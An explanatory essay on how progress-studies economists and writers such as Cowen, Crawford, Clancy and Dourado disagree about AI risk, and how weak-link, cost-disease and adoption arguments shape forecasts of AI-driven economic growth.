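# Expected speed of AI-driven growth and the split over AI risk among progress economists

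## Who the progress economists are and what they disagree about

The progress movement is a loose network of economists, writers, company founders and funders who study how growth and invention happen and want more of both. They regard the rise in living standards since the Industrial Revolution as one of the best things that ever happened to humanity, and they do not assume it will continue. They disagree about artificial intelligence (AI). Some of them, like some of the growth economists they read, think AI could cause human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity could not recover. Others think this is unlikely. Those who discount the risk often expect AI to spread slowly and add little to growth, while those who take it seriously often expect the economy to grow by 10 to 30 percent a year. The two groups may also differ in what they want, not only in what they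 forecast.

### The movement and its people

The movement began with an essay in The Atlantic, *We Need a New Science of Progress* (2019). Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen complained that hardly anyone studied progress, by which they meant the economic, scientific, cultural and organisational advances that have raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. Many scholars studied parts of the subject, but in fields that had little contact with each other. Collison and Cowen wanted a field closer to medicine than to biology, with treatment as the goal. One of their examples was research funding. In 1980 the US National Institutes of Health gave twelve times as much money to scientists under 40 as to scientists over 50, but by the time of the essay the older group received five times as much as the younger. Few people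 were trying to find out whether this change was an improvement.

Progress economists cared about small differences in growth because growth compounds. If living standards rise by 1 percent a year, children reach adulthood 35 percent better off than their parents. At 3 percent, they are about 2.5 times as well off.

The essay doesn't mention AI or use the phrase "Great Stagnation", though worry about stagnation motivates it. Cowen had argued in a short 2011 book of that title that the American economy had used up its easy sources of growth (free land, mass schooling, and the great inventions in transport, electricity and communications) and had reached a technological plateau. In *Progress Studies*, an interview with Cowen, Jon Baskin presents the new discipline as a response to that plateau.

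Cowen teaches at George Mason University and is the best-known economist in the movement. Collison keeps a public list of early responses to the 2019 essay, and three people on it, Jason Crawford, Matt Clancy and Eli Dourado, appear repeatedly in the dispute over AI. Crawford, a writer and organiser, founded the Roots of Progress Institute and hosts the movement's annual conference. He has no training as an economist and previously spent 18 years in software engineering, management and start-ups, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile, *Jason Crawford*. Clancy is an economist of innovation who writes *New Things Under the Sun*, a running review of research in that field. He took over the Abundance and Growth Fund at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, in March 2025, according to its staff page, *Matt Clancy*. Dourado is an economist who writes about technology policy and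 what holds new technologies back.

Charles Jones and Tamay Besiroglu are not part of the movement, but its members read their work. Jones is a Stanford growth economist who has modelled AI as both a source of growth and a possible cause of human extinction. In *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research reports that he is on leave to join The Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI company Anthropic, and that he co-leads a Federal Reserve group on productivity and jobs. Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI, which measures trends in AI, and has argued that AI could plausibly bring explosive growth, about ten times today's rate.

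### Humanity in a car

In the spring of 2021, members of the progress movement and effective altruists tried to work out why they disagreed. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to look for ways to do the most good, and many of them had concluded that the most pressing task was to reduce existential risk, the risk of extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's future. On 31 May, Max Daniel (2021) compared the two outlooks in *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA* and found them close. Both groups considered the Industrial Revolution an enormous and underrated good. But progress people feared that science was slowing, ideas were getting harder to find and growth might soon end. Effective altruists listed the hydrogen bomb alongside the Industrial Revolution as a momentous event, and feared that progress would continue and people would mismanage it.

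Two days later, in *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* (2021), Crawford replied with an analogy in which all of humanity is in a car on the highway of progress. Both sides agree that the trip is good and that, short of a crash, faster is better. People worried about existential risk think the car is out of control, so they want better steering before anyone accelerates, and perhaps some braking. Progress people think the car is already slowing down and want to speed it up again, with better steering as a necessary but secondary goal.

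This disagreement was already, in part, about how fast progress would go. Daniel had noted in a parenthesis that effective altruists are less anxious to keep progress going partly because they expect it to accelerate anyway, above all through AI. Crawford, commenting underneath, called the summary "a good characterization". Replies to the car post made the point more openly. One commenter granted that stagnation lasting centuries was worth taking seriously but thought it much less likely than the other existential risks. He argued that if artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the board) arrived this century, growth would go back to accelerating, as it had through most of history, and more explosively than before. Another commenter was not at all worried that progress might stop. Crawford, by contrast, considered a failure to keep progress going a global catastrophic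 risk in its own right. Peter Hartree, writing under Daniel's post, recalled the investor Peter Thiel telling an effective altruism conference that continued stagnation in the rich world was a one-way path to apocalypse. So one side feared disaster from rapid progress and the other from stagnation. In a later exchange with the editor Clara Collier, *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, Crawford again described effective altruists as seeing progress as nearly inevitable and his own side as seeing it as fragile.

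They also disagree about what they want from the future, which no growth forecast will settle. One commenter on the car post distinguished a road trip from a permanent move. On a road trip the holiday is short, so it makes sense to hurry and missing the last stop hardly matters, but for someone emigrating for good, arriving matters far more than arriving soon. Crawford wondered whether the crux was his sympathy for the view that people who already exist have a stronger claim than people who may never be born.

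Cowen's position rested on a belief about how long civilisation will last, which is separate from both values and forecasts of speed but can decide the argument. In a talk at Stanford he had guessed, half in jest, that advanced civilisation had some 600 to 800 years left. Daniel explained why such a guess matters. Over 500 years, growth of 3 percent a year gives 21 doublings and growth of 2 percent gives 14, so people end up roughly a hundred times richer at the higher rate. If civilisation lasts for millions of years, physical limits end exponential growth early in either case, and the extra percentage point matters very little compared with any change in the odds of survival.

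In *The Crux*, a follow-up to Crawford's question, Nick Whitaker warned against describing the disagreement as a grand clash of philosophies, because opinions within each community varied too much. The same caution applies to describing it as a clash of forecasts.

### Three speeds

In 2021 "speed" mostly meant the pace of progress in general. In arguments about AI it can mean three things, and people switch between them. Capability speed is how fast AI systems become able to do new tasks. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use by firms, governments and households. Growth of output is the yearly rise in what the whole economy produces, after inflation. If a model becomes able to draft a sound contract, law firms may still take years to let it do so, and national output will then rise only to the extent that drafting contracts was a bottleneck.

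Computing shows how far the three can diverge. Jones points out, in a passage that appears in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), that a computer on an ordinary desk now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. That is a doubling roughly every two years for half a century. Computers spread into nearly every office and pocket, but the American economy kept growing at about 2 percent a year.

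Some economists now expect the same gap for AI. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) hold that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way and will continue. But they think growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. Their view therefore doesn't fit a division of people into believers and doubters about "fast AI".

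Doubling times are easier to grasp than annual growth rates. An economy that grows at a yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth a year | Years to double | Size after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 |
| 2.5% | 28 | 1.3 |
| 10% | about 7 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |

TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026) reports Cowen's forecast that AI will add half a percentage point a year to American growth. If growth would otherwise run at 2 percent, that is the step from the first row to the second. It takes seven years off the doubling time, which is a large gain by the standards of economic policy. Moll and Imas's baseline would double the economy in 14 to 18 years. Explosive growth, at 20 to 30 percent a year, is far faster than either. Over a child's 13 years of school, the economy would grow by nearly 30 percent at 2 percent a year, and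 to 30 times its original size at 30 percent a year.

The dangers of AI could arrive before rapid growth does, so it matters which of these speeds a worried person has in mind. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that "weak links", tasks that limit total output because nothing else can stand in for them, will delay the large economic gains from AI. The same weak links may bring the risks forward, since damage to a single link can cause serious harm. His example is an AI with superhuman skill at software engineering, which a malicious person could use to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Such an attack requires neither ten percent growth nor the slow adoption of AI by institutions such as hospitals and ministries.

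### The claim to be tested

The common explanation of the split includes claims about correlation and cause, but the correlation could easily exist even if the causal claim is false.

The correlation claim is that, among people who treat progress as a central good, those who expect AI to change things fast are also more likely to fear a catastrophe. If so, a survey of this group should find few people who expect slow change but are alarmed, and few who expect fast change but are calm.

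Some people forecast fast AI progress and are calm about it. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, observes that people worried about AI safety and the most extreme optimists both expect AI to be enormously powerful and transformative, but the worried also see a real chance of human extinction. If there are many such optimists, the correlation between expected speed and worry is lopsided, with little worry among people who expect slow progress and every degree of worry among those who expect fast progress. The correlation could also hold for the speed of capabilities but not for the speed of growth, or the reverse. People who share Moll and Imas's expectation of fast capabilities and moderate growth can help distinguish these cases. If they tend to be worried, then concern tracks expected capability speed, and growth forecasts have only been a proxy for it.

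The stronger, causal claim is that beliefs about the speed of growth produce the concern about AI risk, and differences in values do not. If that is right, two people with the same forecast will be about equally worried, even if one cares mainly about people now alive and the other about the next million years. Two people with the same values but different forecasts will differ in how worried they are.

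The most telling evidence would come from people who change their minds. If growth forecasts drive concern about AI risk, an economist who raises a forecast from 3 percent to 15 after seeing new evidence should become more worried, even if their values stay the same. A worried economist who becomes convinced that adoption will take decades should become less worried. If forecasts change and concern doesn't, the forecasts weren't causing the concern. If values were the real source, concern should change when someone gives more weight to future generations, and a revised growth figure should have little effect.

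Even if the economists who forecast faster growth were consistently more worried about AI, their forecasts might not be the cause of their worry. Someone already frightened of AI may find fast forecasts easy to believe. Or a general readiness to extrapolate trends may lead the same person to expect both high growth and great danger. In that case, an argument that changed only the person's growth forecast would not change their fear.

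"Concern" is also ambiguous. It can mean how probable someone thinks a catastrophe is, or how much they would give up to make it less probable. Values directly affect how much someone would give up, but they should not affect the probability estimate, although they may through wishful thinking. Crawford asked whether a cut of 0.001 percent in existential risk would justify delaying progress by 10,000 years, intending the question as an example of bad reasoning. One commenter replied that, in the abstract, he would take the trade. The two could agree on every forecast of capability, diffusion and growth, and on the probability of catastrophe, and still disagree about whether to slow progress. So when people change their minds about the speed of AI-driven growth, their estimates of the probability of catastrophe should change first, and how much they would give up to reduce it may never change.

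## How cost disease and weak links limit growth from AI

Some economists expect AI to improve very fast but national output to respond slowly. Their main reason is cost disease, an effect the American economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. He noticed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming and later manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while industries that hardly improve, including many services, take up more of it. His standard example was a string quartet (Coey 2025). Four musicians need as long to play a piece as they did a century ago, but their pay has to rise enough to keep them from leaving for better-paid work, so concerts get more expensive.

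### Houses and code

Coey illustrates the mechanism with a hypothetical economy that makes only houses and code. Labour is the only input, and at the start half the workers build houses and half write code. People want houses and code in equal amounts, and extra code is worth nothing without a house to go with it. Programmers become 10 percent more productive each year, while builders never become more productive.

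Software firms can then afford to pay more. Construction firms have to match the higher wage or lose their workers, even though each builder puts up no more houses than before. Houses therefore cost more and more relative to code. Code can't replace a house, so buyers keep buying houses and spend a rising share of their money on them. Software needs fewer workers, so some move into construction.

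The economy's growth rate is the average of each sector's growth rate, weighted by its share of spending. In the first year code makes up half of spending, so the economy grows by about 5 percent. After 24 years programmers are about ten times as productive as they were at the start, but code makes up only 9 percent of spending and the economy grows by less than 1 percent a year. Output approaches but never exceeds twice its original level, which is what the country could make if code took no labour and everyone built houses.

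Coey warns against concluding too much from this. Growth falls because code has become so cheap that it makes up very little of total spending, and a country where this happens may be far richer than its growth rate suggests. He compares it to artificial light, William Nordhaus's example of a huge gain in welfare that measured output mostly missed. That seems right for new and better goods, which the statistics handle badly. It doesn't change the outcome in the two-good economy, where people end up at most twice as well off however cheap code becomes. Coey concedes in a footnote that measured growth tracks living standards if the way people divide their spending depends only on prices, not on how rich they are.

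His other reply is a stronger argument against the pessimists. Inventors can make one good a better substitute for another, and they have reasons to do so. String quartets play no faster than they used to, but recordings and broadcasts gave listeners something close to a concert at a tiny fraction of the cost, as Baumol himself acknowledged in 1967. When one sector becomes enormously productive and another doesn't improve, anyone who can replace the expensive product with a cheap one can make a lot of money. Coey credits Cowen with pointing out that more sectors may prove replaceable than one would expect. But Coey admits that code is unlikely to replace a house, and people may keep wanting some services because a human provides them.

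### The weak-link formula

The elasticity of substitution is a number for how easily one input or good replaces another. Above one, a plentiful input can take over from a scarce one. Below one, the scarce input limits output however abundant the others become, which is the case of Jones's weak links. The arithmetic is simplest at an elasticity of 0.5:

Y = 1 / (b/X + (1 − b)/L)

Y is total output, b is the weight of the tasks that machines have taken over, X is the productivity of those tasks, and L is the productivity of the remaining tasks. X and L both start at one, so Y does too. If X becomes infinite while L stays at one, b/X falls to zero and Y equals 1/(1 − b).

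| Weight of automated tasks (b) | Output if X = 2 | X = 10 | X = 100 | X infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | no limit |

If machines became infinitely productive at half of the economy's tasks, output would only double, and a tenfold improvement at those tasks would bring most of that gain. If the share were 90%, output could rise tenfold. The limit disappears only if the share reaches 100%, so the last few tasks matter far more than their number suggests.

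A doubling spread over 20 years adds about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth. On top of the usual 2 percent, that would be a very large boom for a rich country, though far from explosive, and it would end when the doubling was complete. The same doubling in five years would add nearly 15 points a year. The formula limits how far output can rise but doesn't determine how fast, so even a firm believer in weak links could expect a few years of very rapid growth.

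It also holds labour fixed in each task, as if people whose work had gone to machines stayed at their old desks. Suppose instead that people did all the work at the start, and that those whom machines replace can move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as anyone. With half the tasks automated, twice as many people work on the other half. L rises from one to two, and output quadruples instead of doubling. With nine tenths automated, L rises to ten and output rises a hundredfold instead of tenfold. Over 20 years the two gains come to about 7 and 26 points a year, and 26 points is explosive growth. Real workers retrain slowly and often not very well, so the truth presumably lies somewhere between the fixed and the mobile case. (Coey's economy happens to follow the top row of the table exactly. Its workers move freely, which helps, but its goods can't replace each other at all, which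 hurts just as much.)

### From O-rings to an economy of tasks

In 1986, cold made the rubber O-rings on the space shuttle Challenger brittle, they leaked, and the shuttle exploded. The accident helped inspire Michael Kremer's 1993 model of economies in which one failed step can ruin the value of all the others, according to Conversable Economist's summary of Jones's article in the Summer 2026 issue of the Journal of Economic Perspectives. Kremer's model is part of the research on "weak links" in production.

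Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, combined this idea with Baumol's and applied both to AI. They wrote that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They started from the puzzle that machines have been taking over work for two centuries, yet America's growth rate and the share of its income that goes to owners of capital stayed roughly level in the twentieth century. In an earlier, simpler model by Joseph Zeira, every step of automation raises both.

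Weak links can explain this. Automation gives machines more tasks, which raises capital's share of income. But machine-made goods also get cheaper, and because people don't buy proportionately more of them, spending shifts towards whatever still needs human labour. Aghion and colleagues modelled a case where machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The economy grows at a steady rate, capital's share settles at around a third, and workers keep the rest even as their share of tasks shrinks towards zero. A century and a half of 2 percent growth therefore doesn't show that automation was unimportant, because automation may be what kept growth at that rate.

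Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure this. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in American production and estimate, decade by decade, how far machines had taken over each one. By this count, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti infer that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. But better machines helped mostly because people kept finding new tasks to give them. If automation had stopped in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, Jones and Tonetti estimate that the country would have lost 87 percent of its later growth in total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital.

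Jones and Tonetti call their use of the chatbot "heroic", and their results depend heavily on it. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, the 3.6-point lead of machines over people in private business falls to 0.1. The estimates have also changed between drafts. The abstract posted on Cowen's blog in February, in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), put the lead at 5 points or more. By the end of March the corresponding figure was 3, and Jones and Tonetti warn in the manuscript that the numbers may change again.

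### How much would infinite software be worth?

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3, which makes the weak links weaker than in the table above. They base this on studies of how easily capital replaces labour across the whole economy. One survey of those studies gives an average of 0.3, and some recent papers find 0.4 to 0.7. These estimates include the effect of automating tasks, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower.

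They also point to the half-century boom in computing power. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its owners should be collecting a growing share of national income by now. Instead, that share rose to about 4.3 percent in the dot-com years and has since fallen to 3 percent. This is good evidence about past computers, which did a limited set of things, but weaker evidence about a technology that might do most things. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from The Anthropic Institute, use an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and note that published estimates range from below one to above one.

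Jones and Tonetti use these numbers to estimate how much GDP would rise if tasks with a share *s* of GDP became infinitely productive overnight and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by (1/(1 − *s*)) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so infinite software would raise GDP by 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and by about 1 percent at 0.3. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise it by 18 percent. Conversable Economist reports a similar figure from Jones's journal article, in which GDP would rise by 19 percent if AI replaced all cognitive labour and that labour made up half of the economy's inputs. The formula gives that figure at an elasticity of 0.2, while an elasticity of 0.5 would double GDP.

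One parameter therefore accounts for a good part of why the estimated gains are small, and the assumption that workers don't change jobs accounts for some of the rest. In the 18 percent case, machines have taken over the work of half of all labour. If those people moved into the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, with capital unchanged, the same equations would give a gain of nearly 50 percent, which is still strikingly small given infinite productivity in everything a person can do at a computer.

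### Two simulated futures

These calculations only compare the economy before and after a change, so Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop to model growth year by year. Output funds research, which produces ideas that improve machines much more than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and, with it, spending on research. Jones and Tonetti model a slow and a fast scenario. In the slow one, AI continues the pattern of American private business since 1950. In the fast one, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where they have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

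They don't claim to know whether machines will eventually do every task, so each version has three possible endings: people always do about 3 percent of tasks, the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, or machines take over the last task at a definite date.

| | AI continues past automation | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the medium run | 2.5% a year by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
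| 3% of tasks always need people | growth eventually falls towards 0.5% | growth eventually falls towards 0.5% |
| Human share dwindles towards zero | growth climbs very slowly towards 19% | explosion before 2060 |
| Machines take over every task | explosion in the distant future | explosion before 2060 |

An explosion here means that income in the model becomes infinite at a finite date, which is best read as a sign that the model no longer describes anything real. In the slow version, income in 2060 is only 13 percent above the old trend. The three outcomes look the same in growth figures for 75 years, so nobody living through those decades could tell which one was coming. Jones summed up slightly faster results at a Stanford reunion in May 2026 by saying, "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" In those results, growth in the quick version reaches 13 percent by 2040.

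The explosion depends on how strongly the loop feeds itself, which Jones and Tonetti express as a single number. As the human share of tasks approaches zero, growth explodes if the number is above one and otherwise settles down. Roughly, they add the rate at which people improve to the yearly rate of automation multiplied by 1/(1 − σ), then divide the total by the growth of output. For the computer industry that is (0.5 + 1.43 × 4)/3, or about 2. For private business it is (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, or about 1 (their exact figure is 0.95).

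A value of 0.95 is very close to the threshold for an explosion, which is why growth in the slow version eventually approaches 19 percent, though this takes far longer than a lifetime. With an elasticity of 0.5 and everything else unchanged, the same rough calculation gives 1.3, and the slow version explodes too. The conclusion that past trends lead to no explosion is therefore fragile, much more so than the finding that any acceleration along this path would be gradual.

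The other condition concerns the tasks that are never automated. If people still do 5 percent of tasks and machines become infinitely good at the other 95 percent, the formula with an elasticity of 0.3 gives an economy about 3.6 times its original size. After that, the economy can grow only as fast as people get better at the remaining tasks.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in this model is specific to AI. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where it would be most profitable. He also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers can grow through investment, to relieve the shortage of slowly improving human workers. He doubts that parameters fitted to the past 40 years or more, such as how hard new ideas are to find,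 will stay the same once AI helps find them.

The point about incentives is weaker than it looks as a criticism of the slow version. Nursing and teaching have been expensive for decades, so inventors have had every reason to automate them, and the measured rate of automation already includes what they achieved. AI may give inventors better tools, in which case past rates would be a poor guide to future ones. Leaving out digital workers is a more serious omission. If AI can do a job outright, the supply of people no longer limits how much of that work gets done, and slow growth in labour was the main constraint in the simulations. Coey acknowledges that such extensions are far easier to propose than to build.

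### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reached an even lower figure with a method that hardly relies on weak links. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than a tenth of a point a year. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. A saving of 14 percent on a little under 5 percent of tasks would produce his result.

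Korinek and colleagues use the same formula but split it into more factors. In their middle scenario for 2030, labour's share of income is 0.6, AI affects 30 percent of labour's tasks, people use it for 40 percent of the work within those tasks, and the saving from each use is 0.45 on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying these gives 0.032, a productivity gain of about 3 percent.

Acemoglu's estimate does not use the elasticity of substitution, because how well tasks replace one another makes almost no difference as long as the changes are small. The estimate depends on how many tasks he thinks AI will affect and how much it will save, so it is a judgement about what AI will do within ten years, turned into a growth figure. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices on these points and, as Jones and Tonetti report, arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, at least seven times as much.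 Jones can accept far more capable AI than Acemoglu does and still forecast slow growth, because his low figures come mainly from the tasks that AI leaves undone.

The method takes the list of affected tasks as given, so it excludes work that AI learns to do later unless someone adds it to the list. It also leaves out new products and any help AI gives to research. Because it estimates productivity, it doesn't count the extra machines that firms buy once machines become more useful. That last omission can be large. In Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario, productivity rises by about 3 percent by 2030, but GDP rises by 8.3 percent.

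Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario is a useful check on the argument because it keeps the elasticity at 0.5. AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI, and growth reaches 15 percent a year. The growth comes from AI taking over a large amount of work within a few years, with almost no contribution from faster research. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The scenarios have no probabilities attached and stop in 2030, so they don't show how long such growth could last. But weak links of this strength evidently allow a burst of rapid growth if AI becomes capable enough and firms adopt it fast enough.

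### Whether machines ever do the last tasks

Jones expects AI to have large but delayed effects. The abstract of his journal article, reprinted in Taylor (2026), *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*, calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. He told the Stanford reunion that AI would change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. To illustrate the delay, he cited self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the American defence research agency DARPA held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

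Growth in the simulated economy stays slow because people still do a long tail of tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples include helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. They expect people to keep doing such work for at least several decades.

In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor, who had heard Jones speak, disagrees with him about timing and very little else. He expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest simulation, and thinks Jones's model would produce the higher forecast if it used his assumptions. He argues that the elasticity of substitution between human and automated tasks stops mattering once no important task needs a human. He expects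 AI and general-purpose robots to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of the listed tasks growth requires. Dementia care and sport may stay human, but he doubts that they would delay factory construction.

The weak-link formula treats every task as essential, so output stays finite if even one task stops improving. In a real economy, people can do without some services or use less of them, and a football match doesn't limit the output of steel. If the tasks that are slow to improve are mostly of this kind, Jones and Tonetti's ceiling is too low for the production of machines and energy, even if it is about right for the things people enjoy.

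The blogger's date is harder to defend. He relies on the evaluator METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. That length has risen steeply, but the measurements come largely from software tasks, and he assumes that physical work will follow the same curve. He points to robots that have learned dexterous movements as a sign that better software can make up for clumsy hardware. Jones and Tonetti's data, on the other hand, end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, so they could hardly show a change in trend that began with recent AI.

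Some resources will still be scarce even if robots arrive on time. AI doesn't create land or minerals, as Conversable Economist points out, and physical goods will still need energy. Bayesian Investor expects that after 2030 these kinds of limits will replace human labour as the weak links, and that the economy will by then be growing many times faster than it is today.

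## Why slow adoption and institutions lead some to expect modest growth

A few tasks that are hard to speed up can hold back a whole economy, but it is still unclear which tasks those are and how long they will stay that way. Tyler Cowen thinks most of them involve people and institutions, which change slowly however good AI models get.

Cowen (2025) gives nine reasons for his view in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*. In the last, he says he is about as optimistic about AI technology as the average of the people he hears from, many of whom work in the field. He could therefore agree with someone who expects explosive growth about the capabilities of every model released in the next ten years and still disagree about GDP.

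### Cowen's nine points

He starts from cost disease. Much of the American economy already consists of slow, inefficient sectors that the government runs or subsidises, and he expects them to adopt AI late and use it badly. He once told someone from the AI world that the way to convince that person would be a visit to a Faculty Senate, where professors debate how to run their university.

His clearest example is medicine. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, patients wouldn't get ten times as many drugs, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would still have to approve each one, which would limit the pace. That seems right about the number of drugs but too strong about their value. A company with ten times as many candidates can put forward the best tenth, and since most drugs that enter clinical trials fail, better candidates could lead to more successes without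 more trials.

Besides regulators, he lists slow adopters, employees who hate AI and energy shortages as bottlenecks. In remarks to The Economist that he reposted in July 2025 in *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, he added data constraints and human stupidity. He argued that the stronger AI becomes, the more the weaknesses of everything else hold it back.

The O-ring model is a more extreme form of this argument. In Kremer's original version, a job's chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step. Suppose a law firm drafts contracts in five steps, and people get each step right 90 percent of the time. Now suppose AI takes over four steps and a person keeps the fifth.

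| Who does the work | Contracts without a mistake | Quality if the worst step sets the level |
|---|---|---|
| People do all five steps | 59.0% | 90% |
| AI does four steps, each 99% right | 86.5% | 90% |
| AI does four steps, each 99.9% right | 89.6% | 90% |

The first AI raises the number of good contracts by nearly half. The second makes a tenth as many mistakes but adds only about 3 percentage points. In the last column, Cowen uses the stricter version, in which the result depends only on the worst performer, and neither AI helps at all. His example is a basketball team whose opponents keep taking open shots against its weakest defender. He expects humans will soon be the worst performers wherever AI is strongest, so people working alongside a model would hardly notice how much better its successors were. He makes an exception for complex computations that involve no humans.

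The gains stay small only while a person has to do one of the steps, and the same arithmetic gives the firm a reason to automate that step. When people do all five steps, improving one from 90 to 95 percent adds about 3 points to the share of good contracts. Once AI does the other four almost perfectly, the same improvement adds 5 points, and having AI do the fifth step too would make 99.5 percent of contracts good.

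Cowen also argues from wages. People with higher IQs earn only modestly more, and he infers that adding more intelligence to the economy wouldn't raise productivity dramatically. This is probably the weakest argument on the list. The wage gap is measured among people, who can each work only one person's hours, whereas a firm can run thousands of copies of a model at once. An inventor's wage also leaves out most of what other people gain from the invention. Cowen anticipates the objection that machines will go far beyond the human range, but he answers it with the O-ring model again, so the argument from wages adds little to that model.

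He doubts that standard growth models will settle the question, because AI is partly extra labour, partly extra capital and partly higher productivity. He compares AI to Star Trek technology landing in the backyard. People then have to work out how to fit it in with everything else they do, and he looks at how past technologies spread for a sense of how long that takes.

Cowen says electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, and electricity overtook steam as the main source of horsepower in the American economy 38 years later, in 1920, according to *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, an essay in Inference Magazine. Factory production took longer to change, about fifty years from the invention of electric motors, according to Crawford's newsletter, Roots of Progress. A steam-powered factory drove all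 its machines from one engine through shafts and belts, and an owner who only swapped the engine for a large electric motor gained little. Owners gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. Cowen expects AI to spread faster than electricity did, but he doesn't say how much faster.

His other historical argument is that growth has been strangely smooth. North America has changed beyond recognition since 1600, yet growth has rarely been very far from 2 percent, even with a depression and several major wars. Cowen admits that he can't explain this, and he advises anyone else who can't to distrust forecasts far from 2 percent. Aghion and colleagues suggest that a steady rate of automation may have kept growth steady. If they are right, the smooth record doesn't show that growth would stay near 2 percent with a technology that automates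 work much faster.

In a podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Cowen what he would say to a farmer in 2000 BC who used bottlenecks to argue that growth could never reach 2 percent. Cowen said he would tell the farmer it was going to take a long time, and the farmer would agree. That is a good answer about timing, but in giving it, Cowen concedes that growth can jump to a rate nobody alive has seen.

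### Half a percentage point

Cowen estimates that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth, though he calls this "very much a guess." Most people wouldn't notice the difference from one year to the next, but he says compounding would make the world very different after a few decades. He also says market prices show no sign of a rapid transformation.

Over 30 years, an economy growing at 2 percent a year becomes 1.81 times its original size, while one growing at 2.5 percent becomes 2.10 times its original size, or 16 percent larger than the first. At the faster rate, Americans in the 2050s would have incomes they would otherwise have reached about seven years later. That is a lot of money, but "very different" seems too strong for the output figures alone.

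Cowen repeated the number in 2026. A description of his keynote in New York on 21 May, which a blogger reposted as *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), gives "human bottlenecks" as the reason growth would rise only from about 2 to about 2.5 percent. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that Cowen told the same audience AI will change most jobs without causing mass unemployment. In a conversation with Joel Hellermark of the AI company Sana, Cowen adds that 2.5 percent growth would be enough to fix America's budget deficit problems. He also expects AI to take ten years or more to make science itself more effective in many fields, though he counts coding as a kind of science where the advances have already come.

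His estimate didn't change during 15 months of very rapid progress in AI. His theory implies it shouldn't have, since a better model doesn't speed up the FDA. But this also means that advances in AI alone couldn't prove him wrong, and only faster institutional change or faster growth could.

### Dourado's four industries

Eli Dourado had come to a similar view two years earlier. In *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), he wondered whether AI might change everything except the economy, as he thinks computers and the internet did. Only large industries can shift national productivity much, so he asked what was holding back each of four large industries.

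In housing, the obstacle is land-use policy, which people fight over in local politics. The internet hadn't displaced estate agents, who still took nearly 6 percent of the price of most American homes. In energy, anyone who wants to build a power line, a pipeline or a solar farm on federal land faces years of delay and lawsuits. AI might discover a better battery material, but the power line would still need permits. Rules such as the ban on supersonic flight over the United States, then 50 years old, hold back transport. In health, he cites figures from the news site STAT that show the cost of a clinical trial rising from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, and he blames most of the increase on dysfunction in the industry.

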